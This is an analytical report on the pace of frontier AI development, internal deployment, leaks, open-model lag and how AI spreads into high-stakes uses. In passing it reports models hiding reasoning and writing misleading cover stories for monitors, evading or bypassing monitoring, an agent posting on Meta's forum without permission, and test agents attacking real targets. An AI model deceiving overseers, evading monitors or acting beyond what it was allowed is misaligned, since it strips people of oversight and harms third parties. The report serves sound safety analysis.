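Heads of AI companies have argued that no developer can slow down very far alone. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other two steps depend on others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match that commitment.

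Pachocki had gone further a few days before, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports. He expects AI to help bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and worries that progress in monitoring won't keep up.

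The limit would rest largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and give a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then

*perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)*

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

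This measure is useful because it tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models. They can also calculate it during pretraining, long before a model can use tools or reach customers, so a limit on it would apply much earlier than a decision about release.

A limit on perplexity would also be easy to dispute. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. One reason is that labs divide text into tokens differently. If one lab's tokens are twice as long as another's, a model with the same skill would score 16 instead of 4, because it has to get two of the shorter tokens right at once. He also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques like step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could respect the limit and still build a much more capable model. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal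 code, and outsiders can't verify them.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be limits, which can change over time, on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Altman and Brockman also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

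Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if other developers adopt a number and a milestone, but the post contains neither and doesn't specify who would enforce them. Altman himself described the plan as a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. According to InfoCom, Amodei presented proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development a few hours earlier the same day. Unlike a common standard, a law could bind a company that preferred not to join.

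### Staff who doubt that some models can be released

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published the most direct evidence so far that releases might stop. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. Her sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and said that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

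Some sources think researchers can fix the problems, others want companies to stop training new models, and a third group would keep the most advanced models inside the companies. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version of the third approach in which customers could use some of a model's abilities through products for business, science or mathematics, without access to the full model.

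The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. It reproduces no test transcripts or internal documents, so readers can't tell how often the models misbehaved, how severe the tests were, or whether the sources had seen the results themselves. Two dozen sources is a lot for an article of this kind, though few compared with the thousands of people who work at the two companies. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones.

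Published evidence supports part of what the sources said. According to OpenAI's own card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, so it would not be very surprising if a stronger, unreleased model were better still. The claim that some models can never be released is much harder to support. It is a prediction about what safety researchers will fail to achieve, and even the sources disagree about it.

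An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. Neither company denied that the debate was taking place or promised to withhold a particular model. Exame notes that the companies did not announce a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI had begun offering GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the article appeared.

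### Whether people hold back valuable technology

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputes the assumption, common in predictions of continued release, that nobody can resist a technology this profitable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value and that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, genetic researchers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments and later agreed on rules for the rest.

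She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are "feebler than commonly thought". Her best example for AI is human cloning. Many countries have barely pursued it, although they have no explicit agreement not to and she thinks it would make them more competitive.

Grace's list shows that restraint is possible but not how common it is, because she collected cases where people held back and did not count those where they went ahead. Many of her cases also involved legal controls that AI lacks. A drug company can't sell a vaccine without a regulator's approval, a government can refuse to license a nuclear reactor, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. AI developers in the United States need no comparable permission, and their customers already depend on earlier versions of the product. The comparison would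 be much stronger if legislators created such controls. Several of the technologies were used late and in limited ways instead of being abandoned, so a forecast based on them would predict a longer delay before release.

A related argument is that people don't deploy what they know to be unsafe. A company's executives would suffer along with everyone else if their model caused a catastrophe, and they would face lawsuits and lose customers after even a much smaller accident. On this view, companies sell flawed or biased systems today because the harm is modest compared with the benefits, but they wouldn't release a model if they had compelling evidence that it would kill people on a large scale.

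That is probably right when a danger is so clear that nobody disputes it. OpenAI gave up a launch over much milder faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. But the evidence is rarely so clear. Developers usually face a model that passes most of its tests and fails a few, and they know it may have recognised some of the tests it passed. What the staff have seen can then be consistent with both "we don't know that it is unsafe" and "we know that it is safe enough", but the first is much easier to establish.

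The risk that someone releases a dangerous model grows with the number of developers. Suppose five companies each have a model with the same hidden danger, and each has a 90% chance of noticing it and holding back. If they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. With ten companies, that chance rises to about 65%. Shared evidence would reduce the risk, because one company's discovery could warn the others, and an enforceable common limit would reduce it further. Without either, the timing of a release depends largely on the least cautious company with a comparable model.

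## How AI reaches the world without a public release

A company that decides not to release a model usually keeps using it. Its staff give it tasks, contractors rate its answers, and evaluators have it attack practice networks. A thief may also copy the weights, or another developer may publish a model with similar abilities for anyone to download. Any of these could lead to an accident, and some begin months before any public release.

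### Work inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, collects the few public facts about how long models stay in-house. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before launching it. It finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Three cases are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that half a year is not unusual.

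Stix and colleagues expected developers to use their best models mainly to automate AI research, because AI researchers are scarce and expensive. Anthropic's figures support this. In August 2026, its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Over August, that comes to about 22 million agent-hours, as many hours as 11,000 people work in a year. Neither article gives the share of agents that ran on unreleased models.

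The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. Stix and colleagues sort these into reading, writing and executing. An internal agent might read the company's secret research code, write code to train its own successor, and add that code to the company's systems without an engineer's approval. It might also be able to change the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues call much of this speculative, since they found no public evidence of what internal agents are allowed to do. They also suspect that internal safeguards are weaker, because safeguards often make a model less useful and the company doesn't risk losing customers over an internal model. Some researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

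Anthropic has since described some of its safeguards, including an automated monitor that screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those transcripts reach a person, according to Mint.

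These numbers don't measure the fault rate, because some of the blocked actions were probably harmless and nobody can count the harmful ones that the monitor missed. If every block was correct and the monitor caught 99% of harmful actions, about 215 got through in August. If it caught 90%, more than 2,300 did. Most of those would presumably have been minor, but people saw only about 50 cases a week, so almost all the checking depended on other AI systems. Monitors can fail in practice. In summer 2026, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily paused access to an internal model that had got around the company's controls.

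A model's output can also reach the public when the model itself is not released. Meta used TestGen-LLM only internally, but it wrote code for Instagram and Facebook. More recently, an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, according to Business Today. A flaw in software that millions of people use could do much more damage than a flawed proof.

Stix and colleagues also thought companies might increasingly keep their best models to themselves, because selling access helps competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic still release models, but Business Today, citing Axios, describes their unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. A company can therefore sell one generation while using the next itself.

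### A wrong answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026 an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, another engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's permission. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

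Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton said that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response", and that the engineer could have avoided the problem if they had known better or made other checks.

A person made the harmful change, as Meta says, but the agent had also acted without approval by posting to the forum. The human check failed too, because the person followed the agent's recommendation without catching the error. Under the OECD's definitions, this was an incident if the two hours of unauthorised access harmed anyone, and a near miss otherwise. NDTV doesn't identify the model behind the agent, so the case is evidence about internal agents in general, not about unreleased models in particular. The users whose data were exposed had no part in the exchange and couldn't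 opt out of it.

### Why tests reach real networks

A test in a sealed environment can show only what a model does with the tools inside it. Real attackers search the web, download software and try things the test's designer never thought of. Evaluators who want to know how much a model would help an attacker therefore have a good reason to connect it to the internet.

Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents live internet access in July 2026 so that they could find their own tools. AISI also switched off the classifiers that filter misuse, to measure what the models could do without them. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems but not from the internet, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI accepts that its evaluation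 design contributed to this, and points out that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested.

Outside contractors add further chances for error. The security company Irregular, which builds such tests, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it gave a practice target an invented company name that happened to match a real domain. The environment had internet access, so a handful of runs targeted the real domain. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration for giving its models internet access in an Irregular evaluation, although their instructions ruled it out. Tests that don't involve hacking can also reach real systems. *Our latest work*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists an incident in which agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed the institute's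 website.

Training also involves large numbers of people. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic used to collect feedback from contractors, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, a filter for biological risks never ran on the system because a setting meant for internal testing had disabled blocking and logging. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and staff who read 62 of the flagged ones found no useful help for an attacker. No harm seems to have followed, but the system got as much use as many commercial products, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had left it out.

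Independent oversight can also add to the exposure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators and plans to give them access comparable to its own employees'. This means more accounts and networks through which an unreleased model could do something unintended, but it is probably a good trade, because outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not publicise.

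### Leaks and theft

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them, though Meta had not decided to make them public. Within weeks, volunteers were running a small version on ordinary laptops. Meta could not recall the copies, and in July it published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The original models were weak by today's standards, so the episode is better evidence of how easily weights can leak than of how much harm a leak would do.

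Theft would be harder to detect than a leak on a public forum, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and the company, which still has its own copy, may not notice. Stix and colleagues name foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. They also mention intruders who secretly run their own jobs on a company's computers, and employees who misuse a model or tamper with the training of the next one, but they treat all these dangers as outside the scope of their report. Theft matters for the forecast because whoever steals a model can run it without the developer's monitoring, which removes one of the checks that might stop a fault from doing harm.

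### How far open models trail closed ones

An ability can also reach the world when another developer publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI found, using its index of general capability, that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), found a similar gap using a different index. On that index, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

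The lag between closed and open models has varied a lot. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open "reasoning" model four months after OpenAI released its first. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

*How far behind are open models* examines 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. For each one, it sets a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a target and the first open model reaching it. Across about 110 measurements, the lag was 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Open developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better than they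 are. On private tests, the outside companies that run open models sometimes run them badly, which makes the models look worse than they are.

Hacking ability matters more for accidents than general scores do. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed closed models by 4–7 months on cybersecurity, down from 6–10 months in its earlier tests. GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, but only one from seven months earlier in longer exercises on simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of 6–7 months for the cybersecurity gap.

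| What was measured | Lag of open models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| General capability, Epoch's index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
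| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

### What one developer's restraint buys

Suppose a company builds a model with a dangerous ability and withholds it. If open models trail closed ones by about six months, the company's restraint delays the danger by roughly that long. After that, anyone will be able to download an open model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

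Other closed developers can shorten the delay further. In April 2026, the same month Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI could still add safeguards and cut off customers who misused its model, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

Even a short delay can help if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. From these it built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A few months' warning would help a software company get such fixes to users faster.

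There are several reasons to doubt that the delay would equal the measured lag:

- **Unmatched abilities:** the estimates look backwards. They record how old a closed model was when an open one caught up with it, and leave out everything that open models still can't do. An ability that a company withholds today might take much longer to match.
- **Time inside the company:** the clock starts when a closed model comes out. If its developer had already used it for six months, a lag of four months after release means ten months after the ability first existed.
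- **Copying:** a developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is known as distillation. Outsiders can't do this with a model that nobody outside can use. Since companies were selling most of their best models when researchers measured these lags, widespread restraint would probably lengthen them.
- **Computing power:** the weights may be free, but running thousands of copies is not. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

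The limit on computing power matters more for large operations than for a single attacker. A criminal who downloads an open model can't run 30,000 agents, but may not need to. Epoch AI also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones.

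Defenders can download the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. That seems true of hospitals, but less true of a technology company with its own security staff.

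### Exposure that outsiders can't count

Internal work adds a very large number of uses to the forecast. Most of them can't hurt anyone outside, and a monitor may stop some that could. Testing adds far fewer uses, but its fault rate is much higher because evaluators often switch off the safeguards and ask the model to attack something. In AISI's evaluation, about one run in twelve led to action against real targets. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's one blocked decision in 47,000, because a run contains many decisions and Anthropic's figure counts decisions that a monitor stopped. Open weights, leaks and theft add uses that no developer can monitor or stop.

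Outsiders can observe only fragments of what AI models do in internal testing. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails during such testing. Most of the results are not public, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused tangible harm. The total may sound worse than it is, because companies deliberately provoke such behaviour in safety tests. Outsiders can't calculate how often it occurs without knowing how many tests were run and under what conditions.

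The published figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic estimated that the productivity gains it saw would have to be about ten times larger to double its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate, and guesses that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough. If that guess is right, more capable models could be in use inside the companies sooner than Anthropic's estimate implies.

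The law requires companies to disclose little about their internal use of AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most duties begin when a company releases a system externally, and that internal use doesn't produce public signals like customer complaints. The summaries that SB 53 requires are an exception, but they go to a state office and concern catastrophic risk, so a forecaster can't use them to count agents, permissions or minor failures.

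## How fast released AI spreads into uses where errors matter

Outsiders can't measure what AI companies do internally, but they can survey people who use released models. An error in a released model can harm a patient or drain a firm's bank account only after someone builds a product around the model and someone else uses it for medicine or payments. Often a manager or regulator also has to allow that use.

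*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will take decades to spread into uses where errors matter. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed economies gradually and stayed under human control.

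### From a new model to a consequential use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on the legal website Jotwell illustrates the three with legal research. Creating a new language model is invention, building a better research tool on it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

They also divide diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change around it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan described how programmers first experimented with "vibe coding", letting AI write software with little supervision, and then developed more careful methods. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in programming.

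His model for adaptation is how factories adopted electricity. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric power but kept the old layout, and they gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, once they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The 40-year delay in this history was in productivity, and accidents can happen much sooner. A badly wired motor could electrocute someone on its first day, decades before the factory made good use of it. Similarly, an AI agent with access to a company's database can delete it long before the company has worked out how to profit from agents. Forecasts of accidents should therefore count exposure from early adoption.

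### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion

Their first premise is that habits and organisations change slowly even when a product is cheap and easy to get. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI spreads most slowly where errors do the most harm. They had earlier collected about 50 cases of institutions making decisions about people with software that predicts what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of the software relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the type of model behind modern chatbots. Because these cases all involve institutions, they are weak evidence of how quickly doctors or lawyers will adopt tools they can start using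 alone.

Their main example of why caution makes sense is a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which makes medical records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could partly rely on doctors' own judgment that a patient had the condition. This shows how hard such tools are to test, but it also counts against the premise, since a seriously flawed tool reached patients before its failure became clear.

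Regulation and liability are supposed to slow the spread of AI into uses where errors matter. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety, but they argue that this stopped once regulators made the companies bear the costs. They think careless companies can also suffer in the market, as some makers of self-driving cars did. They also cite the rule that halts trading when prices move too far. Regulators tightened it after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, so it is better evidence that people prevent accidents from recurring than that they prevent them from happening in the first place.

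Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI mostly through how they deploy it. An organisation can give an agent only the access it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and design it to enter a safe state when it malfunctions. Like Gwern, they doubt that having a person approve every action can last. In terms of the formula at the start, most of these measures reduce the share of faults that nobody catches. The measures work only if organisations adopt them, and their essay excludes military AI because so much of it is classified.

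### Doctors who don't wait for their hospitals

The best-known reply came from Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he argues that professionals have largely bypassed their institutions to use AI. Some doctors type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether they have missed anything, which he considers a much deeper use of AI than a sepsis score. He also cites a 2024 study that found the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79%.

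Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures count risky and harmless uses together. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors who let a chatbot decide for them also risk being sued for malpractice and violating professional codes.

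Both sides can be right because they are counting different things. AI has spread quickly as an adviser but slowly as a decision-maker. AI that only advises can still cause harm, since people sometimes follow bad advice. A Meta employee, for example, exposed company data by following an agent's recommendation. AI can also make a doctor safer if it catches more mistakes than it causes, and counting users doesn't show which of these is happening.

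Other critics accept much of the argument about diffusion. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, grants that organisations slow diffusion and that AI is less reliable than its test scores suggest, but objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That could be true without making the first accident happen any sooner. *Lab vs. Life* is more relevant to timing, because it raises the possibility that developers can't build AI as capable as people "in an ivory tower". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI would have to learn it on the job, where mistakes have serious consequences. If AI could learn it from simulations instead, one of their reasons for expecting slow diffusion would be much weaker.

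The largest disagreement is about AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to remove the obstacles, since a more capable system would still need clinical trials, permits and customers. But they concede in a footnote to the *Guide* that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if self-improvement succeeds. Narayanan attached a similar condition in his 2026 talk. Forecasts of slow diffusion therefore deserve less weight as AI companies automate more of their own research.

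### What the adoption figures count

Estimates of AI adoption in the US depend on what is counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that at the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI in some way. Allen thinks much of the gap between these figures arises because the firms most likely to use AI are those with at least 250 employees, which make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers.

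Weighting by firm size probably explains less of the gap between 18% and 78% than he suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same Census survey that produced the 18%, gives more weight to firms with more employees and arrives at only 32%. The weighting closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest presumably comes from how the surveys phrase their questions and whom they ask. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may know more about their firms' use of AI or be more eager to report it.

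The Census survey is the best source for the trend because it goes to a large sample of businesses every two weeks. It asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks, and since November 2025 it has counted use in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about 50% a year. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau then changed "artificial intelligence" in the question to "Super Intelligence". The share was 25.0% in the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November, so the new wording doesn't seem to have changed the answers much.

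Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison reported by TechInformed. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

Most firms that use AI don't use it much. In the *Microstructure* study, 57% of them had it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small businesses that had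 been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI in 2026, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

| Share | What it counts | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | US firms that used AI for anything in the previous two weeks | October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| 40.7% | The same, for firms with 250 or more employees (average of six surveys) | To October 2026 | Willison |
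| 35% | US workers who used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week | November 2025 | Allen |
| 12% | US workers who used it for work every day of the previous week | November 2025 | Allen |
| 69% | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that use AI, according to executives | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| 86% | Small US firms from one training programme that use AI | August 2026 | The Tribune |

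Consumer figures are larger still, with OpenAI reporting more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. But that count includes anyone who opened it once in a week, whether for a recipe or a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once it ran out of curious early users, growing from 100 million users to only 200 million in a year. The number of users then quadrupled over the next year or so.

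### Medicine, finance, infrastructure and the military

Hospitals and banks do not lag behind the rest of the economy in using AI, so caution has not kept it out of high-stakes industries altogether. In early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the national average. However, this sector also includes childcare, and nursing homes used AI about half as often as doctors' offices. In May, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with about 14% of retail businesses, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

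These numbers don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the survey doesn't distinguish a clinic that writes its newsletter with AI from one that diagnoses patients with it. They do show that organisations where errors matter already use the tools, and moving from newsletters to diagnoses takes fewer steps than adopting AI for the first time. A similar shift has happened at the small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey. The share of AI users among them who applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell. About three quarters of the users had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

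Infrastructure is harder to assess because a power company that drafts letters with a chatbot looks the same in a business survey as one that lets AI control a substation. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest slow change. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Nuclear plants use narrow, purpose-built tools to automate tasks that need superhuman speed, while people control the plant as a whole.

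Armed forces publish even less about how they use AI. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that made Google's Gemini model available to about three million military and civilian staff. That figure doesn't show how many of them use the model to choose targets and how many use it to summarise reports. Military use may grow faster than civilian use, because secrecy weakens outside checks and a government at war has strong reasons to accept risk.

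### How much people let agents do alone

A firm that asks a chatbot for advice a thousand times a day may run less risk than one that lets a single agent make payments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few large studies of this difference. It covers Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and about a million actions by agents that customers built on its models.

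Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, ending in January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that users were learning to trust the agent with more. They may well be able to trust it with still more, so autonomy could keep rising even if models stopped improving.

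New users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), so the interruptions don't necessarily show that users were watching for dangerous actions.

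Among the customers' agents, people were less involved in complex tasks, where they might seem most needed. A person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Over all tasks, 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed impossible to reverse.

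If the 0.8% of actions that were irreversible were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.992^100). They are probably concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers. Claude itself classified the actions, customers may have had checks that Anthropic couldn't see, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent, so the study shows that there were not yet many agents in medicine or finance, but little else about them.

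Narayanan thinks this shortage exists because agents have become capable faster than they have become reliable. A firm can safely rely on an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, but not on one that fails at random 30% of the time, and standard tests would give both a score of 70%. When his team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, capability rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and used in a high-stakes role, but not all three. Firms may try to combine all three anyway, even if it doesn't work yet. Narayanan mentions companies that rushed to automate and then ran into problems, for instance when an agent deleted production data.

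### What a software update can and can't change

People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to buy an expensive computer and wait for faster connections, but most people and firms already own what they need to use an AI agent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new abilities now reach users immediately, but they think this has made AI spread only slightly faster, because people still have to change how they work. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

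But use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides for itself when to reason, as Narayanan and Kapoor also report. Use rose because the company had changed the default, not because users had learned anything new, and a supplier of accounting or office software could do the same with agents. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the small-business owners who used AI used agents, but 54% used AI features inside software they already had, such as QuickBooks, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). An update that let those features make payments could multiply the number of agents in a week.

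A software update can't install a surgical robot or get a medical device approved. New medical treatments often need 10–15 years of trials with thousands of patients, even if AI designs them quickly. But physical equipment gives less protection where computers already control it. An AI agent with the right password could operate a modern pump or power switch without new equipment.

### How quickly exposure could grow

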